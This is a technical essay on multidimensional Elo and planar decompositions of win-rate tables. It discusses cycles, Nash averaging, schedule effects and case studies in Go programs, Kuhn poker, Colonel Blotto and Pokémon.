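Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. It gives each program a single score, so its log-odds around the cycle sum to zero, apart from rounding, and it cannot get all three right. With one plane, mElo predicts all three favourites correctly.

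The plane reduced the total error over all eight programs from 0.85 to 0.35. Total error here is the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates. Averaged over the 56 off-diagonal entries, the typical error fell from about 11 to about 5 percentage points. The logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from 1.41 to 1.27.

Adding a plane was bound to improve the fit somewhat, because it gives Elo 11 more free numbers, on top of its original seven, to match the 28 win rates between eight programs. The 11 come from two coordinates per program, minus two for centring the points and three for changes to the drawing that preserve areas. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the errors against the table of win rates itself and describe no separate set of test games. So the example shows that a plane can represent the cycle, but it is weak evidence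 that a plane would predict new games better.

The cycle also depends on Zen's 60% win rate against the value version. An evenly matched program would win at least 60% of 20 games about a quarter of the time, but at least 60% of 100 games only about 3% of the time. *Game Arena* (2026) shows how easily small samples produce cycles, using a tournament in which language models played Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. The full set of 31,472 games contained no cycles, but samples of 1,000 games contained two on average.

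*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) compared Elo with a vector model on eight large datasets, predicting each game before its result was known. Statistical tests rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight, yet Elo had a lower average loss than the vector model on five. On games between human Go players, the vector model had a loss of 0.637 against Elo's 0.644. But TrueSkill, which rates each player's skill with one number and tracks how uncertain that number is, had a lower loss still, 0.632, so the vector model's gain over Elo is not good evidence of cycles in human Go.

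Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success mainly to sparse data, since a model with more numbers per player makes more mistakes while it is learning. This doesn't explain the result on their chatbot leaderboard, where each chatbot had over 23,000 comparisons on average. The vector model gained nothing there because even its best fit in hindsight was hardly better than the best single scores. Their comparison is a little unfair to mElo because their vector model, unlike mElo, has no separate ratings, so its planes have to learn the ranking as well as any cycles.

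### Moving the centre

In mElo the points in each plane average to zero, so the origin is at the centre of the pool of players. Moving the points away from this centre changes the game. If we add 0.62 to the second coordinate of every move in the rock-paper-scissors table, the log-odds of rock beating scissors become

1.07 × (0.93 + 0.62) − (0 + 0.62) × (−0.54) = 2

up to rounding. Scissors still beats paper with log-odds of 1, and paper and rock are now evenly matched. This is the game between A, B and C from above, with rock as A, scissors as B and paper as C.

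The general rule follows from multiplying out the formula. Adding a to every first coordinate and b to every second coordinate leaves the old advantage in place and adds s(A) − s(B), where

s = b × (first coordinate) − a × (second coordinate)

The shift adds a ranking. With a = 0 and b = 0.62, the scores s are 0.67 for rock and −0.33 for each of the others. These equal the row averages of the A, B, C game.

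This gives two accounts of the same results. In one, the players have ratings of 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, plus a balanced cycle. In the other, they have no ratings, and the points are off centre. Even perfect data would fit both equally well. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prefer the second kind of account. They criticise mElo for imposing the ranking part in advance, and apply the standard form to the whole log-odds matrix instead. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that taking out the ranking first doesn't always give the closest fit for a given number of planes, but recommend it because a row average is easy to understand as average performance.

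### Duplicating a player

An average depends on what goes into it. Suppose someone enters a second, identical copy of paper in the rock-paper-scissors tournament, and the two copies are even against each other. The row averages become:

- Rock: (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25
- Scissors: (−1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.25
- Paper, both copies: (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0

Scissors now has the highest rating and rock the lowest, although no move has changed. The full model still predicts that rock beats scissors with log-odds of 1, because the cyclic part for that matchup has grown from 1 to 1.5 and offsets the new rating gap of −0.5. With a hundred copies of paper, the ratings of rock and scissors would be −0.97 and 0.97.

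Balduzzi and colleagues give the same example with log-odds of 4.6, so that each player beats the next 99% of the time. Adding one copy of C lowers A's rating from 0 to −1.15 and raises B's from 0 to 1.15. Based on these ratings alone, B's predicted chance of beating A is 91%, although A actually beats B 99% of the time.

Near-copies are common in real tables. Seven of the eight Go programs were versions of AlphaGo, so Zen's rating describes its results against AlphaGo, and each AlphaGo version's rating mostly describes its results against other versions. Even the cycle exists only because of which programs were included. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), which first described the cycle, presents it as an example of how adding an unrelated program to the AlphaGo versions can produce intransitive results.

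To fix this, Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which replaces the plain average over opponents with a weighted one. The weights come from a mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets a weight of one third. If a second copy of paper is added, the two copies share paper's third, so all ratings stay at zero. But if one player beats everyone, that player gets all the weight, and results against everyone else stop counting. A small change in the results can also change the weights sharply. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a later method that is also unaffected by copies.

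### Who plays whom

Ordinary Elo ratings also depend on the match schedule, as in the earlier example where rock met scissors far more often than the other pairs did. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever one score per player cannot reproduce the log-odds exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Ratings are final when their expected change after the next game is zero.

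Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairs to connect all the players. Elo can then match every scheduled pair exactly, and the gap between two players is the sum of the log-odds along the chain of matches that joins them. In rock-paper-scissors with log-odds of 1, there are three such schedules:

| Pairs that play | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock–scissors and scissors–paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
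| Scissors–paper and paper–rock | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper–rock and rock–scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each move ranks first under one schedule and last under another. Playing more games would not change this, because these are the ratings that Elo approaches in the long run. Hamilton and colleagues also proved that the final ratings are unique for any fixed schedule that connects all the players. Stable ratings can therefore still depend on the schedule.

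Elo can also misrank players when there is no cycle. Tang and colleagues construct five players with a true ranking from 1 to 5, in which player 2 would beat player 3 with probability 0.6, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time, which puts player 3's rating 4.60 above player 5's. Player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time, and player 4 is barely better than player 5, so player 2's rating is only 0.89 above player 5's. Elo therefore ranks player 3 far above player 2, even with unlimited data.

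If every pair has played enough games, an analyst can avoid this problem by computing the row averages from the win rates, so that each pair counts once no matter how many games it played. The ratings then don't depend on the schedule, but they still depend on which players are in the pool.

Measures of how cyclic a game is can have the same problem. Hamilton and colleagues' measure divides 1 plus the size of the cyclic part by 1 plus the size of the ranking part, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They call a game effectively intransitive if the result is above 1. Rock-paper-scissors with log-odds of 1 scores 3.45. Adding a copy of paper lowers the score to 2, because part of the cycle now counts as ranking.

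### What perfect data determine

For a fixed pool and a complete table of exact win probabilities, the ranking part and the cyclic part are identifiable once we agree to use row averages. The weights of the planes are also identifiable, and so is each plane whose weight differs from all the others, but planes with equal weights can mix. The standard form removes most of the freedom in the blade-chest model. The two lists in a plane must have equal lengths and be at right angles, which rules out stretching and slanting the drawing. Only the angle of rotation remains free, so one plane has one free parameter instead of three, and four planes with different weights have four instead of 36.

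No axis within a plane is identifiable, but the data do determine each player's distance from the centre and the angles between players. A player far from the centre has larger cyclic advantages and disadvantages than one close to it. These distances and angles depend on which players are in the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves are 1.07 from the centre. With a second copy of paper, the standard form puts rock and scissors at 1.26 and both copies of paper at 0.73. The log-odds around rock, scissors and paper still sum to 3, because the ranking part always cancels in such a sum and adding other players cannot change the log-odds between these three.

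The axes are better determined when the two sides of a contest are different in kind. Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same mathematics to programs attempting tasks, such as Atari games. In the standard form for such data, each plane has one axis for programs and one for tasks, and a rotation would mix the two. If the weights differ, each program's coordinate on its axis is fixed, apart from its sign. But when Go programs play one another or chatbot answers compete, every item is both player and opponent, so the results don't distinguish one axis from another.

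## Games with one ranking that seem to need many dimensions

Describing a log-odds matrix can take many planes even when one ranking predicts every favourite. This happens when the odds don't depend on skill in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The number of planes can therefore overstate how many skills matter in a game. Researchers have disagreed about whether the same tables of results show mostly rankings or mostly cycles.

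### Ten players and five planes

Suppose ten people play a card game in which luck limits how much skill helps. The better player always has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of winning, whether the opponent is next in the ranking or last. If the players are listed from best to worst, the log-odds matrix has +1 everywhere above the diagonal and −1 below it.

The standard decomposition splits this matrix into five planes, the maximum for ten players. In each plane, all ten players are the same distance from the origin, and the angle from each player to the next in the ranking is constant.

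| Plane | Weight | Share of squared log-odds | Angle from one player to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.31 | 88.6% | 18° |
| 2 | 1.96 | 8.6% | 54° |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.2% | 90° |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 126° |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 162° |

The number of planes needed grows with the number of players, and representing a hundred players takes 50 planes. With n players, the weight of plane k is the cotangent of (2k − 1) × 90°/n.

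Removing the ranking first, as mElo does, doesn't solve the problem. The ratings fall from 0.9 to −0.9 in steps of 0.2, so they give log-odds of 0.2 for each player against the next and 1.8 for the first against the last. Subtracting these from the actual log-odds of 1 leaves 0.8 and −0.8. In this cyclic remainder, each player beats the next and the tenth beats the first. It holds 27% of the squared log-odds and needs four planes, although no player in the game is favoured against a better one.

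### Building a step from waves

Advantages in a plane depend on the sine of the angle between players. If the players lie on a circle at equal steps, the advantage is therefore a sine wave in the number of places between them. A sine wave rises gradually and then falls again. In the card game, the log-odds jump to 1 as soon as one player is better and stay there. Adding smaller and faster waves brings the total closer to this step. For two players d places apart, the five planes give

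log-odds = 1.26 sin(18°d) + 0.39 sin(54°d) + 0.20 sin(90°d) + 0.10 sin(126°d) + 0.03 sin(162°d)

| Places apart | Plane 1 | Planes 1–2 | Planes 1–3 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1 |

The first plane alone predicts all 45 favourites, and the other four only correct the odds. But the second plane, taken alone, contains cycles, such as player 1 beating player 3, player 3 beating player 5 and player 5 beating player 1. An analyst trying to interpret that plane might invent a second skill to explain it.

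Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, found this pattern in a version of Colonel Blotto with three zones, worth 1, 2 and 4 points. Each player divides the same number of troops among the zones and captures those where they have more troops than the opponent. The third zone is worth more than the other two together, so whoever captures it wins. If the players tie there, the second zone decides. If they tie in both, their allocations are identical. The possible allocations therefore have a strict order, like words in a dictionary, and the higher one always wins.

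In that order, the table of results is again a matrix of +1s and −1s. The allocations trace half a circle in the first plane, one and a half circles in the second, and two and a half in the third. Strang and colleagues call the later planes "corrections that gradually finesse the first disc game, not distinct trade-offs". They also prove more generally that if the advantage in a game depends only on the difference between two players' values of one trait, and that trait has a limited range, a series of planes can represent the game, with one plane for each wave.

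They report that the first plane captures 90% of the structure and the first two capture 95%. These figures appear to be square roots of the shares of squared size, which are 81% and 90% when there are very many players. The later planes shrink slowly, so accounting for 99% of the squared size would take about 20 planes for a game with a single relevant trait.

### Rankings and cycles with the same weights

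The weights of the planes can't show whether a game is a ranking or a cycle. Suppose three players meet in pairs, and the favorite in every matchup has log-odds of 1. If A is favored over B, B over C and A over C, the players form a ranking. If C is favored over A instead, they form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Both games have a single plane with weight √3, and all the players lie 1.07 from the origin. Only the angles differ, with the players at 0°, 60° and 120° in the ranking, all on one side of the origin, and spaced 120° apart around it in the cycle.

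Reversing all of one player's results moves that player's point to the opposite side of the origin but never changes the weights. Reversing B's results turns the ranking into a cycle in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that, in a single plane, one ranking predicts every favourite if all the points lie on one side of a line through the origin. They also proved that if the points surround the origin, going round it gives a cycle that includes every player.

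They also proved that the standard form contains at most one plane of the ranking type. We can rotate such a plane until every player's second coordinate is positive. The standard form requires lists of coordinates from different planes to be at right angles, but two lists of positive numbers can't be, because the products of their matching entries add up to more than zero. Since the first plane of the card game is a ranking, the other four had to look cyclic.

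### Transitive but not additive

Since Bertrand and colleagues don't remove a ranking first, they can classify a game by its largest plane. If that plane is a ranking, they call the game transitive. They then give each player two scores. Consistency, v, is the player's second coordinate after the rotation, and strength, s, is the first coordinate divided by the second. In that plane,

log-odds that A beats B = v(A) × v(B) × (s(A) − s(B))

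Strength determines the favourite, and consistency affects how strong a favourite that player is.

The second score can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If each player plays each opponent once, A averages 1.1 wins and B averages 1.4. Elo ratings match these totals, so they rank B first, even though A is the favourite against both opponents. One plane reproduces all three win rates and ranks A first.

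However, the word "consistency" can mislead, because the results determine the order of the players but not how consistent each one is. In the three-player ranking above, the most symmetrical rotation gives B a consistency of 1.07 and the other two 0.54, although every player has the same odds against every weaker opponent. Rotating the drawing by another 20° changes A's consistency to 0.19 and C's to 0.82 without affecting any prediction.

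Bertrand and colleagues tested the method on tables of results between programs that play board games, poker and StarCraft II, hiding 20% of the matchups. On average, their planes predicted the hidden win rates better than Elo, and better than mElo while using fewer numbers per player. The largest gains were on Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. Extra planes did not help on Connect Four or on Quoridor with a 4×4 board, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

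The comparison is somewhat unfair to mElo, because the tested version subtracts average win rates, while the original subtracts average log-odds. On artificial data from a pure Elo game, which the original mElo can fit exactly, the tested version had a mean squared error of 0.0027, while Elo's was almost zero.

They also built a game that mixed Elo ratings and a cyclic plane in equal parts. The error on hidden matchups was 0.036 with Elo, 0.034 with one plane and 0.0025 with two planes. One plane can represent a ranking or a cycle, but usually not both at once.

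Extra planes would improve the predicted odds even in the card game, so better predictions don't prove that a game has cycles. A better test would compare the planes with a model that gives each player one score and fits the curve that converts score differences into odds. If that model predicted equally well, the extra planes would only be correcting the curve.

Bertrand and colleagues studied human play using more than 4.7 million games between strong chess players on the website Lichess and more than 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. They kept only pairs of players who had met many times. With more than 80 games per pair, all the chess players lay on one side of the origin. StarCraft II did not give such a clear ranking even with more than 200 games per pair. They concluded that both games are transitive, and that chess is more transitive than StarCraft II.

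The paper's title says that real-world games are transitive, not additive, but these results support a narrower claim. The label "transitive" describes only a game's largest plane, and a game with a large ranking plane can still contain many small cycles. The chess players were all rated above 2200, and pairs who have met more than 80 times may not be typical even of players at that level.

### Counting planes by favourites

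The largest plane can also make a ranking look like a cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, by Nelson Vadori and Rahul Savani, gives an example with five players in a strict order, whose table splits into two cyclic planes. In the first plane, the last-ranked player beats the top-ranked one. Some favourites in the game win 99.5% of the time and others only 50.5%, and the planes mainly reproduce the large margins. Vadori and Savani describe such cases as rare.

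Their remedy is to transform the margins before fitting. An increasing transformation that treats wins and losses symmetrically doesn't change the favourites, so the analyst can choose one that makes the table easier to fit. In the simplest version, the margin is x = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning. The analyst replaces each x with tanh(βx)/β, computes Elo ratings from the new table and then reverses the transformation to obtain predictions. A large β shrinks big margins to almost the size of small ones.

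In the game where Elo wrongly ranked B above A, the margins are 0.1 for A against B, 0.1 for A against C and 0.9 for B against C. With β = 20, they become 0.048, 0.048 and 0.050. A's total margin is now 0.096, B's is 0.002 and C's is −0.098, so Elo ranks the players correctly. The totals now mostly reflect how many opponents each player beats. Vadori and Savani proved that a large enough β gives the right order for any game with a strict ranking and no ties.

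A more flexible version uses a neural network to learn the transformation and fits the planes mainly to identify the favourite in each matchup. The relevant count is therefore the fewest planes that can reproduce the signs of the entries, whatever their sizes. Every strict ranking needs one plane by this count. In the card game, scores from 10 down to 1 give differences with the right sign in all 45 matchups, so the count falls from five planes to one. Rock-paper-scissors also needs one plane, so the number of planes still doesn't distinguish a ranking from a cycle.

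Counting only favourites makes the result sensitive to close matchups, because a 51% favourite counts as much as a 99% favourite. The method also gives all players in the same cycle the same rating. If the tenth card player were a narrow favourite over the first, a cycle would run through all ten players and give them the same rating, even though the old ranking would still predict 44 of the 45 favourites.

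Vadori and Savani tested the method on nine games, including Go, Hex and tic-tac-toe on small boards. Across all matchups, including the 90% they trained it on, it correctly identified between 95% and 99% of favourites, more than Elo in every game and at least as many as the ordinary planes. But on the hidden 10%, it did worse than the ordinary planes in eight of the nine games and no better than Elo in six. In Go on a 4×4 board, for example, it predicted 79% of the hidden favourites, compared with 86% for the ordinary planes and 80% for Elo. The ordinary planes beat Elo on hidden matchups in seven games, which supports Bertrand and colleagues' finding that extra planes can improve predictions.

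Vadori and Savani took their tables from the same collection as Bertrand and colleagues but describe the games very differently. Vadori and Savani drew 81 samples of up to 100 players, and in 67 of them a single cycle ran through every player. Most of their samples of Go had such a cycle, although Bertrand and colleagues class Go as mostly transitive. The two descriptions can both be correct because they depend on different results. A cycle through all the players exists whenever no group of them beats everyone outside it, and narrow upsets between close rivals can be enough for that, while the largest plane depends more on the big margins.

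### Cycles at middling skill

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the shared tables and investigated at which skill levels cycles occur. For each board game, the researchers generated about 2,000 programs, from strong players to players that tried to lose, and removed duplicates. They then found the same kind of mixture that Nash averaging uses and made the programs in it the first cluster. They removed this cluster and repeated the procedure until no programs were left. A program that beats all the others forms a cluster of one, while rock, paper and scissors form a cluster of three, so large clusters suggest many cycles.

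The clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller at the top and bottom, a shape that Czarnecki and colleagues compare to a spinning top. They argue that middling players have many different styles that counter one another, while the best players have fewer weaknesses to exploit. In Colonel Blotto, however, the clusters kept growing towards the top. The researchers also found the spinning-top shape in results from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, but caution that it may reflect the training process, which created new versions to beat earlier ones.

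They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves as a code to identify itself, then wins or resigns according to a table agreed in advance. Since people don't play this way, the result is weak evidence about cycles in ordinary games.

Random variation can produce the same shape even when players have no distinct styles. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues give each imaginary player one skill score and add an independent random number to each matchup. Most players have middling scores, so the gaps between them are small and the random numbers often change which player is favoured. The best and worst players have fewer close rivals, so they appear in fewer cycles. Reproducing the table of matchups exactly for 1,000 players would take 500 planes, even though each player has only one skill score.

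Human games show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed more than a billion games from two chess websites and found the most cycles at middle ratings. *JiangJun* (2023), which presents a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports the same for that game. The chess result is compatible with the clear ranking Bertrand and colleagues found, because they looked only at strong players.

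Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles make it harder for middling players to improve their ratings. But the cycles peak between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, where there are the most players, and crowding could produce such a peak, as it does in the random game. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether the same players form the same cycles in a second set of games. Cycles that come from playing styles should reappear, while those due to chance mostly should not.

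## Poker, Colonel Blotto and Pokémon: dimensions checked against known rules

An analyst who knows the rules of a game can check whether its planes correspond to anything in them. Strang and colleagues did this for Colonel Blotto with equal zones, where the planes matched ways of dividing troops, and for Pokémon, where they matched the types the designers gave the creatures. Researchers have also interpreted the planes of a simple form of poker as betting behaviour. These games are the best evidence so far that planes can have a readable meaning. But the researchers named the planes using what they already knew about the players, and in Pokémon some of that knowledge may have gone into the table of results before the analysis began.

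### Planes instead of axes

Strang and colleagues named their method Principal Trade-off Analysis after principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a table of measurements. Suppose a tailor takes ten measurements of each of a thousand customers. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of measurements that varies most between customers, which would probably reflect overall size. It then finds the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each component is a single axis, and the first would rank customers from small to large.

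Principal Trade-off Analysis applies the same idea to a table of results, splitting it into planes using the same standard form as multidimensional Elo. In both methods, the planes are at right angles to each other, and the first few approximate the table as closely as that number of planes can. Strang and colleagues note that the blade-chest model uses an equivalent construction, but fitting it doesn't guarantee right angles or the closest approximation.

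The parts are planes because a single axis can't produce a nonzero skew-symmetric table. One component contributes a(A) × b(B) to the entry for A against B, where a and b are lists with one number per player. A player's entry against themselves must be zero, so if a(A) isn't zero, b(A) must be. A's entry against B must be minus B's entry against A, which is a(B) × b(A) and therefore zero. Since a(A) isn't zero, b(B) must be zero for every opponent B, so the whole table is zero.

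In a plane, a player's distance from the origin shows only how strongly the plane affects that player's results, and angles go round in a circle, so they don't run from less to more of anything. Neither can be read like the tailor's first axis, where a customer further along is larger.

### Bluffing and calling

Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, such as a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either bets a second chip or checks, which means betting nothing. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player with a jack can win only by bluffing and having the other player fold, and a player with a queen can catch a bluff only by risking a second chip against a possible king.

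A strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each decision. Czarnecki and colleagues count 12 decisions, six in each seat. If the players take turns going first, the table of average winnings is skew-symmetric, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The mathematics of planes therefore applies to winnings in chips as well as to log-odds.

A cut-down version shows where a plane could come from. Suppose everyone always bets or calls with a king, never calls with a jack and never bets with a queen. Players then differ in only two ways: b, the probability of bluffing with a jack, and c, the probability of calling with a queen. Working through the six possible deals in both seats gives

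A's average winnings per hand = ½ × [(c(A) − ½)(b(B) − ⅓) − (b(A) − ⅓)(c(B) − ½)]

This is exactly one plane, with calling on one axis and bluffing on the other. A player who bluffs a third of the time and calls half the time is at the origin and breaks even against everyone. The four most extreme players form a cycle:

| Winner | Loser | Chips per hand | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls, never bluffs | Always does both | 0.25 | Catches bluffs without making any |
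| Always does both | Always bluffs, never calls | 0.33 | Both bluff, but only the loser folds |
| Always bluffs, never calls | Never does either | 0.25 | Steals pots with a jack |
| Never does either | Always calls, never bluffs | 0.17 | Loses less with a queen against a king |

Extra bluffs gain chips on average against an opponent who calls less than half the time and lose chips against one who calls more often. Axes other than bluffing and calling can also describe the same winnings. Rotating the drawing by 45° would mix the two, so that one axis might stand for a general willingness to risk chips on weak cards.

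*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, including Strang, 2025) reports that in Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, the axes of a plane represent betting behaviours such as honesty and skepticism. Honesty would mean rarely bluffing, and skepticism would mean often calling.

The full game can require up to six planes, since a strategy has 12 probabilities and each plane uses two coordinates. This kind of interpretation is easy to check because anyone can read a strategy's bluffing rate from its list of probabilities.

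The layout of a plane depends on the sample as well as the rules. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues proved that sampling some strategies more heavily than others doesn't change the number of planes needed for an exact fit, as long as the sample still covers the same range. But it can change the coordinates, because the standard form makes them uncorrelated across the sample. If frequent bluffers also tended to call often, bluffing and calling would no longer be at right angles in the drawing.

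### Speed, type and generation in Pokémon

In Pokémon, players collect creatures and make them fight. Each creature has combat statistics, such as speed and hit points (the damage it can take). It also has one or two types, such as water or fire, which affect how much damage attacks do. Strang and colleagues used a public dataset of 800 creatures and removed 65 rare "legendary" ones, leaving 735. They analysed the log-odds matrix without first removing a ranking.

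The first plane is a ranking. The creatures lie along a curve that doesn't surround the origin, and their order along it closely follows their speed. This fits the rules, because creatures take turns attacking and speed largely determines which goes first. Vertica's *Pokemon*, a database company's tutorial that appears to use the same battles, supports this finding without using planes. The difference in speed between two creatures has a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outcome of their battle, compared with 0.36 for the difference in attack and 0.11 for the difference in defence.

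The second plane groups creatures by type. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues proved that players with similar results against everyone must have nearby positions, so we would expect clusters if type matters. The water, fire and grass clusters form a triangle around the origin, so they make a cycle in which water beats fire, fire beats grass and grass beats water.

The designers' own table of damage multipliers offers an independent check. *Assignment 3*, a student notebook, includes a version of it. Water attacks do double damage to fire creatures, while fire attacks do half damage to water creatures, so water's net advantage is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The same subtraction for six types gives:

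| | Water | Fire | Grass | Bug | Rock | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Grass | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bug | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Rock | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Ground | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Strang and colleagues grouped the multipliers into five levels to make a similar table, then compared it with each type's average advantage over each other type in the second plane. They found the two "strikingly similar". That is plausible, since a single plane can account for 94% of the squared size of the table above. But they judged the similarity by eye from coloured charts and didn't report a measure of it. They also chose these six types because they lie furthest from the origin, so the comparison doesn't test how well the plane reflects the rules for the game's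 other 12 types.

The third plane mostly corrects the odds for differences in speed, like the correction planes in the card game. In the fourth, a creature's angle follows its generation, the batch in which the designers released it. Each generation has an advantage over the one before, but the advantage is cyclic, so the newest creatures don't dominate. Strang and colleagues see this as a design choice that makes new creatures attractive without upsetting the game's balance.

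The evidence for the generation plane is much weaker than for speed or type. The planes are ordered by weight, and the third has about one fifteenth the weight of the first. The generation plane is the fourth, so its squared weight is less than half a percent of the first plane's. Strang and colleagues left the third plane out of their main discussion because its effect was so small, yet they interpreted the fourth.

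Vertica drops a creature's generation before predicting winners, arguing that it can never affect the outcome. If that is right, the plane can't represent an effect of generation itself. It might reflect something else that changed between releases, such as the mix of types and statistics, or it might be an artefact of how the researchers built the table.

### Did the battles alone reveal the types?

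The researchers had 50,000 battles for the 269,745 possible pairs of 735 creatures. Even if no pair fought twice, more than four in five pairs had no battle in the data. Coverage was probably lower still, because *Assignment 3* describes what seem to be the same 50,000 battles as covering all 800 creatures, including the legendary ones.

Strang and colleagues filled the gaps with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win from a weighted sum of inputs. In their appendix, they list each creature's types, hit points, attack, defence, special attack, special defence and speed, but they don't say which of these, if any, the regression used. They write that their method grouped the creatures by type "without any domain knowledge, access to attribute data" or instructions to look for clusters. That is true of the step that finds the planes, but the regression used to produce the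 table may have had access to attribute data.

To make water beat fire, fire beat grass and grass beat water, the regression needed inputs that combined one creature's attributes with its opponent's, such as "water against fire". With only the creatures' identities as inputs, it would have been a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each creature a single score and so can't produce cycles. Weighted differences in speed or attack can't produce them either, because they also reduce to one score per creature.

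The cycle could also have come from the pairs that did fight, if the researchers kept those results unchanged. But a pair that fought once has a win rate of 0% or 100%, which gives infinite log-odds, so the researchers must have adjusted these results somehow. Most likely, the regression used type information, though this isn't clear from the paper.

The comparison with the designers' table would still have some value, because a regression given each creature's type must still learn from the battles that water beats fire and not the reverse. But giving it the types would undermine the claim that results alone revealed which creatures belong together, because the regression would automatically assign similar results to creatures of the same type.

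A researcher could test the stronger claim by fitting a blade-chest model with a few planes to the battles, using only the creatures' names and the winners. The 800 creatures averaged 125 battles each, and many share a type, so there may be enough data. If a clustering program then produced groups that matched the types without being given them, this would show that the types can be recovered from the battles alone.

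### Three equal planes in Colonel Blotto

The rules of Colonel Blotto determine the result of every matchup, so no regression was necessary. In the symmetric version that Strang and colleagues studied, each player has 75 troops and the three zones have equal value, so whoever captures more zones wins. There are 2,926 possible allocations, and none is best. A player can beat most allocations by copying them and then moving the troops from the zone with the most troops to the other two.

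The researchers drew allocations at random and compared every pair. Three planes reproduced the table of results to about 80% accuracy, six to about 90% and twelve to at least 95%. In further tests with up to 45 troops, the number of planes needed for 95% accuracy levelled off as they added troops but was much higher with four zones than with three. So the number of planes needed depended more on the game's structure than on the number of allocations.

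They found a cycle in each of the first three planes. In the table below, each allocation beats the one to its right, and the last beats the first.

| Plane | Example of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | (25, 25, 25) → (70, 0, 5) → (38, 37, 0) |
| 2 | (50, 25, 0) → (25, 0, 50) → (0, 50, 25) |
| 3 | (0, 25, 50) → (50, 0, 25) → (25, 50, 0) |

Plane 1 contrasts spreading troops evenly, concentrating them in one zone and dividing them between two. In each of planes 2 and 3, the strategies differ in which zones get the high, medium and low allocations.

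The three planes have equal weights, which Strang and colleagues attribute to the game's symmetry, since renaming the zones changes nothing. Because the weights are equal, the planes aren't unique. Suppose an allocation is at point p in plane 1 and point q in plane 2. If we replace these points with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 for every allocation, adding and subtracting coordinate by coordinate, the total advantage in every matchup stays the same, as do the weights and right angles of the standard form. But an allocation that was prominent in plane 1 and absent from plane 2 is now equally prominent in both.

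Three planes with equal weights leave nine free parameters, compared with three if the weights differ. Anyone can confirm from the rules that the cycles in the table exist, but the results don't show that they are the game's three basic trade-offs. Another program could return a different mixture that fits just as well and suggests different names.

The names can depend heavily on this choice, as a small change to the rules shows. If the zones are worth 2, 3 and 4 points, a player who takes any two zones still wins, and only matchups with a tied zone can turn out differently. But the planes then have different weights, and each one varies with the number of troops in a particular zone.

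Strang and colleagues expect exact ties in weight to be rare outside toy examples. Near-ties may be more common, and they cause a similar problem in real data because small random variations in the results can determine which mixture the program returns.

The later Blotto planes repeat the trade-offs of the first three on a finer scale, even though all the planes are orthogonal (at right angles). Strang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality "may not be the appropriate notion of independence for trade-offs". Similarly, in the card game, a slow wave and a fast wave were orthogonal although both came from the same ranking.

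Strang and colleagues suggest a possible direction in nonnegative matrix factorization, which builds a table from parts that contain no negative numbers. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* splits a game differently. If a cycle runs through all the players, a sum of planes that each contain that cycle can reproduce which player is favoured in every matchup. The usual decomposition of such a game can include a plane that is a ranking. The planes an analyst interprets therefore depend partly on the choice of decomposition.

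### Where the names come from

Strang and colleagues interpreted each plane by colouring its points according to known attributes, such as troops per zone, speed, type or generation, and looking for patterns. The decomposition itself doesn't use these attributes. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues proved that describing the players with a different but equally complete set of attributes leaves their positions unchanged, apart from rotations and the mixing of planes with equal weights.

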